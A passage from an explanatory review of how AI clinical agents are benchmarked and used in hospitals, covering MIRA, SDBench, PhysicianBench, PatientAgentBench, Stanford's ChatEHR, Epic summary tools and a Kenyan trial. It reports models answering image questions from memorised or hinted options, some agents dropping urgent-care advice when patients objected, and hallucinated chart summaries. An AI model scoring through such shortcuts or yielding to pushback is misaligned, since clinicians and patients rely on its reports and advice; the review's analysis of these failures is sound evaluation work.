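| Asked for a physical examination (percent of cases) | 97.1 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Share of the hospital's blood tests requested (percent) | 51.1 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| Share of the hospital's imaging requested (percent) | 55.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 |

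MIRA correctly diagnosed 30 more of the 311 patients than the board-certified group did, a difference too large to be chance. Each physician worked alone on a separate share of the cases, questioning the same simulated patients and ordering from the same menus as MIRA.

The test menus may explain part of MIRA's lead. To make the task harder for the agent, Ferber and colleagues left out panels, the standard bundles that let a doctor order a full blood count with one click. Physicians had to tick each substance separately in a list of 246, and the average patient's record contained about 36 blood results. Ticking boxes takes a physician time but takes a language model almost none. MIRA's lead was largest on pancreatitis, a diagnosis that depends heavily on lipase and amylase, two enzymes from the pancreas. When Bao and colleagues withheld those two results, Decision2Care's accuracy on the disease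 fell by 54 percentage points. A physician who forgot to order them would have struggled to diagnose it, but in a hospital they would often be included in the routine blood tests for abdominal pain.

The referees for *Nature* raised similar objections to an earlier draft, which had only the mixed group of physicians. One wrote in the *Peer Review File* that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. Another pointed to the scoring of home medications, where the agent matched 94.6 percent and the physicians 5.1 percent. The physicians had often written "continue home meds", as they would on a ward, and the grader counted this as no match. Ferber and colleagues later added the board-certified group. In the published paper, they compare MIRA's home medication list with the hospital's record, and MIRA found 95.2 percent of the recorded drugs.

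Another worry is that the written histories sometimes contained the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues excluded admissions where this happened, and their set has 15 cases of pulmonary embolism and 18 urinary infections. The physicians in the MIRA study saw 45 of each, so the physicians' 77.6 percent, which Bao and colleagues quote beside their own agent's 84.6, comes from a partly different set of patients. In Ferber and colleagues' study, the model playing the patient was told to withhold the diagnosis, and a physician who read all 933 conversations found no case where it revealed it.

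### Prescriptions and admissions

One board-certified physician checked MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients without knowing whether they came from the agent or a human. The physician found no dangerous drug interactions, no allergy conflicts and no doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. Three patients had duplicate treatments that the physician considered reasonable, though the instructions could have been clearer. A check of only 56 patients could miss a serious error that occurs in one patient in 20.

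The physician also checked the details of 468 prescriptions. The dose was wrong in 11, the unit in 8 and the route (by mouth, into a vein and so on) in 15. The dose errors amount to 2.4 percent of prescriptions, or about one wrong dose for every five patients. Ferber and colleagues don't equate any of these errors with harm, and a pharmacist would catch many of them, but hospital order checks exist to stop errors of this kind.

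All the patients in the main test had been admitted, so it could not show whether MIRA would send anyone home. Ferber and colleagues therefore tested a modified version of MIRA on 80 more cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, 38 of which needed admission. It admitted all 38, along with 9 of the 42 patients whom the hospital had discharged. Unnecessary admission is the safer error, but admitting a fifth of the patients who could go home would soon leave an emergency department short of beds.

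In another experiment, the researchers changed the simulated patient, for instance to one convinced of having cancer or one who spoke only German. They describe MIRA's accuracy as stable. Changing the patient's sex had the largest effect, lowering accuracy by 10 points across 80 cases. The drop was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but its confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 17.5 points, so I don't find the result reassuring.

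### Tests that somebody else chose

MIRA and the physicians who competed against it could see only results of tests that doctors in Boston had ordered years earlier. In the version that the referees reviewed, a request for any other test returned "N/A". If an agent asks for an abdominal ultrasound and a chest scan and gets only the ultrasound, it learns that the treating doctors suspected a problem in the abdomen. Nori and colleagues tried to remove this kind of clue from SDBench by inventing the missing results.

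Case selection makes the clue stronger. Ferber and colleagues dropped cases that lacked the imaging needed for the diagnosis, such as a pneumonia without a chest X-ray. This was reasonable, since nobody could have solved those cases from the data, but it guarantees that an agent asking for the right scan will find it.

They also kept only admissions where the emergency department's diagnosis corresponded to the one at discharge, so the treating doctors were right, at least broadly, in every case. MIRA disagreed with them in 64 of the 574. The board-certified physicians' score of 78.1 percent measures how well a physician can reconstruct a colleague's diagnosis through a chat window and a list of checkboxes. It can't estimate how often emergency doctors get these diseases right, because the selection put the treating doctors' figure close to 100 percent. MIRA was better than the physicians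 at this reconstruction, but the comparison doesn't show that it would have done better at the bedside, or that the treating doctors would beat it on patients who weren't selected for having been diagnosed correctly.

Cases that take their test results and correct diagnosis from a stored record can't reward an agent for catching what the doctors overlooked, which is one of the main things a hospital might want an agent for. One of Bao and colleagues' patients had pain in the upper right abdomen after a gallbladder operation, and the cause was a clot in the lung. Decision2Care put the probability of a clot at 0.45 after the abdominal scan and 0.96 after the chest scan, which it could read because a doctor had ordered one. Had nobody done so, the record would probably carry some other diagnosis, and an agent that suspected a clot would have been marked wrong.

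SDBench avoids the "N/A" clue by inventing results, but the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents them, so they will tend to fit it. Real tests also turn up false alarms and harmless abnormalities that mislead doctors. Every SDBench patient has a real disease, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system would diagnose illness in a healthy person.

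Another study, also in Science, compared second opinions from a language model and physicians on emergency cases, so the number of tests each requested was not a factor. The cases came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the source of the MIMIC data. At the early stage, the model named the right diagnosis or one very close to it in about 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 55 percent for physicians, according to the passage quoted in Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses*. The model's lead is much smaller than on SDBench's puzzles and close to MIRA's. Microsoft plans to try its system next at Beth Israel too, on patients in the waiting room, for whom nobody has yet chosen the tests.

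## What the simulations leave out

Benchmark cases differ from real patients in their tests, and they also leave out charts that change by the hour, doctors who phrase requests loosely, and other people treating the patient at the same time. Most omissions make the work easier than it is in a hospital, so scores probably overestimate how well an agent would do there. A few make it harder, mainly because the agent has nobody to ask.

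### One hospital's charts

MedAgentBench and *PhysicianBench* use Stanford's charts, and most of the other tests use MIMIC, from one Boston hospital. *EHR-Complex* (2026), a set of database questions built on MIMIC, acknowledges that its results may not transfer to other hospitals, because the table layout, coding conventions, patients and clinical practices all come from one institution. A search that works in one hospital can fail in another, as it did when the agent looked up breathing rate under the standard code but the hospital used its own.

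Clinical definitions also vary between institutions, so an agent can follow a textbook definition of suspected infection and still give a count that the hospital's staff would call wrong. *CodeClinic* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for clinical concepts, therefore checks the code against labeled cases from the record system in question.

An agent tuned on one hospital's charts will probably score lower at other hospitals. A general model without such tuning could score higher or lower at a new hospital. *AgentEHR* (2026) tests agents on both MIMIC-IV and the older MIMIC-III, which has a different table layout. However, both databases come from the same Boston hospital, so the comparison gives little evidence of how agents would perform with different patients or medical practices.

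Better evidence on transfer comes from *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a related study in which AI agents build statistical models that predict patients' outcomes and the researchers then apply those models to other populations. On sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the models kept only 41 to 63 percent of their score at a new hospital. On eICU, a multi-hospital intensive care dataset, they kept nearly all of it. The original score did not predict which would happen. Agents that read charts may lose less, because they do not learn one hospital's statistics in the same way unless their developers train them on a single server, as Knorr and colleagues did.

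Researchers seldom test a medical model's claimed gain at a different site or in a different population or setting. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026) reviewed 177 studies of medical models that combine several kinds of data. It found such tests in only 28.4 percent of an earlier group of studies and an estimated 20.9 percent of a later one.

### Instructions that do part of the work

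A MedAgentBench task identifies the patient by record number and supplies the lab label, the drug code and the dosing rule. A doctor on a ward is more likely to ask someone to "sort out her potassium". The agent would then have to work out which patient the doctor means, which result is relevant and whose dosing rule to follow.

*M4Bench* (2026) measured how much such help is worth. Its agents calculate clinical quantities from intensive care records, with or without a written procedure. These are some of the average changes in reward for models running in OpenAI's Codex:

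| Quantity to calculate | Change with a written procedure |
|---|---|
| Rate of urine output | +0.46 |
| MELD, a score for severity of liver disease | +0.35 |
| Start of mechanical ventilation and related events | +0.25 |
| Charlson index, a count of chronic diseases | 0.00 |
| KDIGO stage, a grade of kidney injury | 0.00 |

Written procedures probably help agents most when a calculation depends on otherwise unwritten choices, such as which entries count as urine output and over what period. A benchmark that supplies these procedures will overstate how well an agent performs in a hospital that hasn't written them down. If a hospital does write them, the higher score is a fair guide to performance there, but someone has to keep the procedures up to date.

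Giving a model the evidence up front has a similar effect. *CardioLens* (2026) gave two open-weight models heart MRI scans, either with all four types of image at once or with the option to request more. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 51.2 to 40.3 percent when it had to choose which images to request, and InternVL3.5-38B's fell from 41.2 to 21.4 percent. Both models were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Agents in record systems already fetch their own data, so their scores partly reflect this drop, but their instructions still often hint at what to look for, as in the adrenal task.

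Tidy text also helps the agent. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compares a clean test case to an electrocardiogram taken at rest, which can look normal in a patient whose heart fails under exercise. It argues that some failures appear only when a model has to extract the facts from a long, cluttered story. *PhysicianBench*'s rewritten notes may hide these failures.

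### A chart that only the agent changes

In *PhysicianBench*, the record changes only when the agent writes to it. On a ward, a nurse may give potassium at 6 am, after the agent has read the 5 am result and before it places its own order. An agent that doesn't recheck the record will order a second dose. A test with an otherwise unchanging record can't detect this mistake, so it makes agents that don't recheck look safer than they are.

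Agents in these simulations don't see the effects of their orders. In MedAgentBench, the agent must order a repeat blood test for 8 am the next day, but the simulation never reaches that day. *CodeClinic* partly addresses this by following intensive care stays through a series of checkpoints, with the agent carrying forward a summary of its earlier decisions. But the patient's course is prerecorded, so the agent's decisions can't change it.

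Most benchmarks also present one task at a time, with no rules except those in the prompt. An agent that followed MedAgentBench's potassium rule would break the Houston Methodist protocol. Agents scored far lower on *χ-Bench*, which includes a large handbook, though its tasks are also harder in other ways.

Agents finished very few of *χ-Bench*'s cases when 25 arrived together, but interruptions may matter less than this suggests because software, unlike a doctor, can open a fresh session for each case. The score from running cases one at a time is then a reasonable guide, provided that the cases don't depend on each other.

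### Extra actions that cost nothing

Most graders check only for the expected orders, so a score can include successes that a hospital would not accept. If an agent completes 46 of 100 tasks, but in five of those 46 also places an order that a pharmacist would have to cancel, its score is 46 percent even though a hospital would accept only 41 of the completed tasks.

The scores leave out more about failed tasks, since harmless and dangerous failures usually both get zero. Counting needless and harmful actions would lower every agent's score, probably most for the most thorough agents, which could change the ranking. MedCUA-Bench is an exception among the tests described so far because it penalizes unsafe behavior.

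### Tasks a model may have seen

Developers train models on public text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. A model that has seen a question may recall the answer without being able to work it out. This problem, known as contamination, can only raise a score, but outsiders rarely know by how much because they can't inspect the training data.

Tests built on patient records have some protection against memorized answers. The *EHR-Complex* team released its questions and the database programs that compute the answers, but researchers need credentials to obtain the MIMIC records themselves. A model trained on the release might know which query to write without knowing the number it returns. That would still inflate its score, and it would be hard to detect because the model would appear to be searching competently. Developers can also fit an agent to a test without any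 memorization. The resulting drop in score on new tasks can be modest, as it was when Chen and colleagues tried their tuned agent on them.

One way to look for shortcuts is to remove information that a question needs and see whether the model still answers it. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using multiple-choice questions that come with medical images. Their preprint appears to be an early version of *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, a stress test that Nature Medicine published in June 2026.

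The most useful part concerns 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Blind guessing would get 20 percent. GPT-5's results were:

| Version of the question | With image (percent) | Without image (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3 | 37.7 |
| Answer options reordered | 70.9 | 32.0 |
| All four wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 90.9 | 20.0 |

Without the image, GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as chance, so it was getting information from somewhere else. Replacing the wrong options removed the advantage completely. One explanation is that the original wrong options gave hints, since a question writer's wrong answers tend to resemble the right one. Another is that GPT-5 remembered the questions. When a question asks only "What is the diagnosis?", only the list of options identifies it, so new options would prevent recall as well as guessing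 from hints, and the result fits either explanation.

The reordering result is weaker than it looks. After reordering, GPT-5 answered ten fewer of 175 questions correctly without images and eight more correctly with them. Gu and colleagues attribute the gain mostly to chance but interpret the loss as a sign of reliance on format. All the models lost accuracy without images, which somewhat supports their interpretation, but the individual changes are small.

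In another test, researchers took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, which made that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, though the researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. Unlike the other models, GPT-4o usually declined to answer when images were missing, so it scored only 3.4 percent on the 175 questions. Declining would be the right response in a hospital, but the benchmark scores it as the worst.

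These models date from 2024 and 2025. Gu and colleagues found that newer generations did modestly better even under stress, so late-2026 models would probably score higher on the same tests. Few record tasks involve images, but the lesson also applies to any test in which an agent can answer correctly without the evidence. FHIR-AgentBench's empty answers are the closest parallel.

*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a related audit of 16 models. Each model answers ordinary MedQA questions, and those it gets right are altered and asked again. This design needs a control, because a model that guessed right the first time will sometimes guess wrong the second time even if the question is unchanged. Asking the unaltered questions twice would show how much of any drop in accuracy is due to chance.

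### How far scores fall as tests approach practice

If simplified tests overstate models' abilities, scores should fall as tests come closer to clinical work. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, the review of 39 benchmarks, aimed to measure that fall. Its researchers searched four databases up to August 31, 2025, and two of them screened the results independently. Of the benchmarks, 21 test knowledge, 15 test practice and three are hybrids. The metrics differed too much to pool the results, so the researchers reported ranges.

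Leading models scored 84 to 90 percent on the knowledge tests and 45 to 69 percent on the practice tests. The review reports a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points, but it gets that range by subtracting the lowest practice score from both ends of the knowledge range. Subtracting the highest practice score gives 15 to 21 points.

The underlying comparison is also loose. The practice range rests mainly on three tests, each with a different model: o3-mini on DiagnosisArena (45.8 percent), Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on MedAgentBench (69.7) and o3 on HealthBench (60). The HealthBench figure is a rubric score, so it doesn't mean o3 handled 60 percent of conversations correctly. In the review's detailed comparison, scores on the knowledge tests are around 70 to 79 percent, well below the headline range, and the score on a Spanish licensing exam is 69.2 percent, about the same as on MedAgentBench. The researchers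 report "low certainty" in comparisons between benchmarks.

The review puts accuracy on safety tasks at 40 to 50 percent. This figure also warrants caution because it comes from a single benchmark, for which the review elsewhere lists an average of 54.7 percent across six models and 91.2 percent for a specialized medical model.

A comparison within one type of task is more convincing. The review cites research in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82 percent on written cases to 62.7 percent when the model had to learn the same kind of facts through conversation. It is therefore credible that models do worse on practice tests than on exams, but the size of the gap depends on the test and the year. Among practice tests, the best agents now score nearly as well on MedAgentBench as on exams, while no agent tested in May 2026 completed half of PhysicianBench.

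### Nobody to ask

Defenders can reply that benchmarks are also unfair to the agents. A new doctor who finds an instruction ambiguous asks a colleague, but an agent in MedAgentBench has to guess, as it did with the missing hemoglobin A1c results, even when the person who gave the instruction could clarify it in one sentence.

In most of these tests, an agent can't hand a case over. A hospital might be satisfied with an agent that completed half of its cases and passed the rest to a doctor with a clear account of what it had found. The benchmark would score that agent at 50 percent, the same as one that got the other half wrong. The tests also leave out the pharmacists and supervising physicians who would catch some of the errors that the benchmark counts. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* likewise concedes that testing models without human support may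 underestimate them.

The reply is strongest for ambiguous instructions and weakest for errors the agent doesn't detect. The agent in the adrenal task treated its wrong diagnosis as certain, so it would have had no reason to ask. Besides answering questions, people withhold information, change their minds and object to good advice, and a test without people doesn't measure how the agent handles this.

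### A simulated patient with a record and tools

*PatientAgentBench*, which Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues at Amazon released in July 2026, adds a patient played by a language model. The agent serves patients directly as a primary care assistant. It sees the patient's record and has 15 tools for booking appointments, requesting refills, updating details, and handing a case over by messaging the patient's doctor or placing the patient in a queue for a video visit. The tools change the simulated system, so a booked slot disappears from the list.

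A second model plays the patient, using a story and a personality (cooperative, anxious, terse, stoic, skeptical or confused), and the agent has at most 15 turns to find out why the patient has come. Ten models each held 1,200 such conversations. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, with 3 as a pass. They used the same 102 criteria each time and had access to the full story and the log of tool calls. There is no fixed answer for a model to memorize, so contamination is much less of a problem.

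| Model | Task completion, pass (percent) | Clinical safety, pass (percent) | Triage, pass (percent) | Overall score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 98 | 88 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 99 | 76 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 98 | 86 | 4.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 94 | 36 | 3.71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 80 | 46 | 3.45 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93 | 56 | 32 | 3.10 |

Triage here means asking enough questions to judge how urgent the problem is and what care it needs. Nearly every agent did what the patient asked, so scoring only completion would have shown little difference between them, but they differed in whether they asked any questions first. All of them handled obvious emergencies well. The hard cases were routine requests from people with complicated illnesses. For example, when a patient whose record mentioned suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms asked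 to change pharmacies, agents often updated the pharmacy and did nothing more.

Every agent's triage scores fell when patients gave short answers or pushed back. GPT-5.5's scores varied the most, by 0.79 points between personality types. Some of the weakest agents dropped a correct recommendation for urgent care when the patient objected. Even strong agents made mistakes that a written instruction would never have exposed. For example, some Claude models told patients that their appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked July 3.

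The overall score is a weighted average in which clinical safety counts for 2.0 out of a total weight of 8.3. An agent that scored 1 on safety and 5 on everything else would get

```
(2.0 × 1 + 6.3 × 5) / 8.3 ≈ 4.04
```

which would put it fifth of the 11, ahead of every model outside the leading four. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that the overall score is not a safety gate and that readers should inspect each dimension.

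The two judges are also the two top-ranked models. They didn't see which model they were marking, but a model may still give higher scores to work that resembles its own. Eight clinicians also marked 75 of the conversations. The judges' score was within one point of the clinicians' average in 79 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the dimension. That is about as well as the clinicians agreed among themselves, but one point is a generous margin on a five-point scale. On clinical safety, the judges were on average 0.95 points stricter than the clinicians, so the pass rates may be too low. But the sample deliberately included many extreme scores, which may have exaggerated the difference.

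Much of the weakness in triage seems fixable. When the team wrote clinical screening and safety rules into the agent's instructions, the overall score rose by 0.21 points and pass rates reached nearly 99 percent on every dimension. The team based those rules on the benchmark's own findings, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar cases.

PatientAgentBench uses patients generated by a language model. Clinicians rated their profiles as highly realistic, but each patient keeps one personality throughout, whereas a real patient may become frightened halfway through a conversation. The agent can message a doctor, but no nurse or relative can contradict the patient's account. It also can't order a blood test or read years of notes, so a good score is little evidence of how well it would do the work in *PhysicianBench*. Finding out how an agent copes with a full chart, a patient and a busy team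 at once requires watching it in a hospital.

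## Record assistants in working hospitals

Hospitals already use language models in live patient records, but nearly all the evidence from this use concerns reading assistants, which find or summarize what is in a chart and leave any action to the person who asked. An acting agent also writes to the record, for example by ordering potassium. Studies of live use can therefore show how well benchmark results on lookups and summaries hold up in hospitals, but they provide very little evidence about orders.

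### An assistant in a Brussels hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built its own assistant inside its record system, which is made by the US company Epic. A clinician opens the assistant from a patient's chart and types a question. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how it works. The software gives the model, Qwen3-235B, the patient's allergies, conditions, drugs and vaccinations, then adds up to 20 signed documents, stopping at 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words. A fixed rule selects which of the hospital's notes the model receives, whereas a benchmark agent chooses which notes to open. Each answer comes with a list of its sources.

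In a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians, 18 used the assistant daily and 5 gave up after first trying it. The hospital then opened it to all physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it. Griot and colleagues had a model sort the conversations by their opening request:

| Opening request | Pilot, 482 conversations (percent) | Hospital-wide, 14,910 conversations (percent) |
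|---|---|---|
| Find a specific fact | 29.2 | 36.8 |
| Summarize | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Draft a note | 15.1 | 20.7 |
| Help with a diagnosis or decision | 25.1 | 11.0 |
| Other | 1.0 | 5.0 |

After the pilot, the share of requests for help with a diagnosis or decision fell by more than half. This may be because the pilot volunteers were senior physicians and probably more curious than most, while the later users included nurses and students. Whatever the reason, staff mainly gave the assistant the kind of work that agents do best on benchmarks.

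Most people used the assistant lightly. Of those who tried it, 54.6 percent came back at least once a week. Griot and colleagues report a median of one conversation per active user per day, but the total works out to only about 94 conversations a day across the hospital, so the median must count only the days on which a person used the assistant.

Clinicians could rate each answer. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8 percent) in the pilot and fewer than 1 percent in routine use. Of the 190 later ratings, 90 were positive and 100 negative. These ratings don't show what share of all answers were bad, since people tend to rate the answers that annoy or impress them. The most common reason pilot users gave for a bad rating was an omission (6 of 16). They reported one invented statement, that the team was considering palliative care. The notes didn't mention it, although the physician said it was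 true. In another case, the assistant suggested tuberculosis, which the team had not considered, as a cause of low oxygen.

Griot and colleagues chose not to measure time saved or patient outcomes. They conclude that a hospital can't supervise such a system through voluntary ratings and suggest checking a sample of conversations.

### Errors that Stanford's users rarely report

Stanford has checked its own assistant, ChatEHR, in this way. Stanford University (2025) describes it as a tool for gathering information, not for medical advice. In September 2025, the hospital opened it to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians, who first had to watch a training video that told them to verify the answers. In the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training and the tool ran 23,000 sessions (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026, *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*).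 By July 2026, the Shah Lab counted more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions. ChatEHR processes far more of the chart than the Brussels assistant, averaging about 800,000 tokens per session in the early months.

Shah and colleagues measured errors with an automated method that splits a summary into single claims and looks for support for each one in the record. An unsupported claim is a hallucination if it has no basis in the record, such as a procedure that nobody documented, and an inaccuracy if it contradicts the record, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the chart has 3.5. Across 719 summaries from routine use, they found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. The sample covered a tenth of all conversations, so ChatEHR's summaries probably contained around 17,000 unsupported claims in twelve weeks. Most of the errors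 the team read from the earlier pilot involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, or the overall purpose of a workup.

Half of the summaries contained two or more unsupported claims, so an all-or-nothing grader like the one in *PhysicianBench* would fail at least half of them. Yet 72.6 percent of user ratings of patient-history summaries were positive. Perhaps the errors didn't matter to the doctors' questions, or perhaps the doctors didn't notice them. A hospital would respond very differently to these two explanations, but only about 5 percent of users gave any feedback, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right.

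The count can include true statements that the automated check flagged because it failed to find the supporting note. It also misses anything the summary left out, because the check examines only what the summary contains.

Shah and colleagues had no measurement of time saved and estimated the value of the tool instead:

```
100 users × 3 queries × 10 minutes  =  50 hours a day
50 hours × $120 × 365 days          ≈  $2.2 million a year
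```

The ten minutes per query is an assumption. At two minutes, the value would be about $440,000, still far more than the roughly $20,000 a year that Stanford pays for the models. VentureBeat quotes Michael Pfeffer, Stanford's chief information officer, as saying that emergency physicians in the pilot spent 40 percent less time reviewing charts at handoffs. Griot and colleagues cite a more modest result for a related tool, an AI scribe that drafts notes from recorded conversations. In an evaluation at the health system Kaiser Permanente, the scribe saved physicians about one minute in the record per visit.

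Stanford also runs seven automations, which process charts on a schedule or when triggered, without anyone typing a question. One looks for patients who may be suitable for hospice care. Clinicians agreed with 81 percent of the suggestions they reviewed, but only 20 percent of the patients they confirmed were referred to inpatient hospice. Another flags surgical patients who may need a second medical team. Clinicians agreed with 77.9 percent of those flags, and the team saw half of the confirmed patients. A benchmark would count every correct flag as a success, whether or not the patient was referred or seen.

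Results also varied between seemingly similar tasks. In early pilots of ChatEHR's predecessors, two thirds of the summaries written before clinic visits were usable, compared with one in eight of the shift summaries written for nurses.

### How much of the chart a summary covers

Epic sells its own summary tools, and an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues evaluated one of them, IP Insights, across a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main figures. The researchers split 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters into single facts. They developed an automated detector on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' judgments on five, and ran it on the other 671. The detector flagged 11.79 percent of 40,452 facts as hallucinations.

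The headline is misleading because the 12 percent is a share of facts, not of summaries. Summaries averaged about 60 facts, 7 of them flagged, so most summaries probably contained at least one flagged fact. The detector disagreed with the physicians on about 3 percent of the facts they both checked. If all those disagreements ran in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as about 9 percent or as high as about 15 percent. Five summaries are also a small sample for estimating the detector's accuracy.

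Seven flagged facts per summary is three times Stanford's figure, but this does not show that Stanford's tool is more accurate, because the two studies used different detectors and their summaries may differ in length.

On average, IP Insights drew on 5.8 percent of a patient's notes. That can be reasonable, since most notes in a long chart have little to do with the current problem, but the tool could miss an important one, such as the only note that records a penicillin allergy. When the researchers generated 385 summaries a second time, only 37.9 percent had the same meaning as the originals, so two doctors who open the same chart may read different accounts of the patient.

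Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8 percent found the tool easy to use and 45.9 percent felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure looks too high for a tool when about one in eight of its facts is doubtful, though Yesil Science interprets it as a lack of trust.

In a smaller study in August and September 2024, ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried an earlier Epic summary tool on recent charts in a test environment before the hospital deployed it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, sorted the physicians' comments on 147 summaries. Physicians reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information 5 times. One summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although the tool had read the note that said so. Another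 described a heart valve disease as moderate when the cardiologist had called it severe.

That tool ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, which once limited a summary to two notes. Current models can take in far more, so this cause of omissions should matter less now. The count of 46 is probably too low, because a physician can report a missing fact only after finding it elsewhere.

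### Approval by staff in practice

All these tools rely on a clinician to check the output before acting on it, but clinicians often miss errors. In a simulation reported by Medical Economics, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, and all but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.

A pilot at NYU Langone Health compared AI-written and physician-written accounts of the hospital stay for 100 general medicine admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, but the senior physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Automation bias is the tendency to trust polished machine output and overlook its mistakes. A hospital that judged the tool by how little staff edited its drafts would have concluded that the AI wrote better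 summaries.

In a ten-week pilot at Stanford, software built on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays each night and emailed them to 11 physicians. Epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that the physicians used AI text in 57 percent of 384 discharges and that missing details remained the main concern. According to TechTarget, the drafts had a low potential for harm, the physicians reported less burnout, and the time savings were modest. The researchers describe the software as agentic because it works through several steps, but it only emails drafts, and the physician decides what goes into the record.

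### A randomized trial in Kenya

The strongest evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. As the officers type their notes, a tool called AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the entries and warns them about possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after a prompt from the tool, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

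Penda's first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. All the clinicians surveyed thought it improved their care. Neither result shows whether patients did better, so Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomized trial at 16 clinics between April and July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

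| | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 patients | 17 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | | | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | | | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Median length of consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | |

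An odds ratio below 1 means fewer events with the tool. The ratio for treatment failure is below 1 even though the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, because the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool prevents treatment failure.

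The notes and plans improved clearly, but the outcomes did not. One reason is that only about 2 percent of patients had a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Epocrates reports that detecting a modest benefit in this setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

Another reason is that clinicians often didn't follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 91.8 percent as at least mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 19.5 percent of the warnings fully, 57.3 percent partly and 23.2 percent not at all. The panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified. If it approved of all 195 decisions to comply fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805. A model with a higher benchmark score might correct some of the bad warnings, but most of the potential benefit was lost because officers didn't fully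 follow the good ones.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 of the tool's responses, found hallucinations in 50 of them (3.4 percent). Some came from misreading local conventions, such as taking "FGC", which Penda's staff use for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. The tool also flagged an oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The reviewers judged 115 responses (7.8 percent) to be actively harmful. At least 65 of these contained no hallucination, so counting only hallucinations would miss more than half of the harmful responses.

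### Systems that can write to the record

In the studies above, the software never acts on the chart by itself. Several commercial products go further:

| System | What it does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc assistant | Answers questions and drafts text | Check the answer and decide whether to use it |
| ChatEHR automations | Flag patients | Confirm the patient and make the referral |
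| Stanford's hospital summaries | Email a draft | Use, edit or ignore it |
| AI Consult | Warns about possible mistakes | Follow or dismiss the warning |
| Epic's AI Charting | Drafts notes and queues orders | Review the note and sign the orders |

AI Charting works from the conversation between doctor and patient. Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes it as queuing orders, which in record software ordinarily means that an order has no effect until a clinician signs it. The clinician therefore has a chance to catch a wrong drug, but the studies of approval give little reason to expect that a busy clinician always will.

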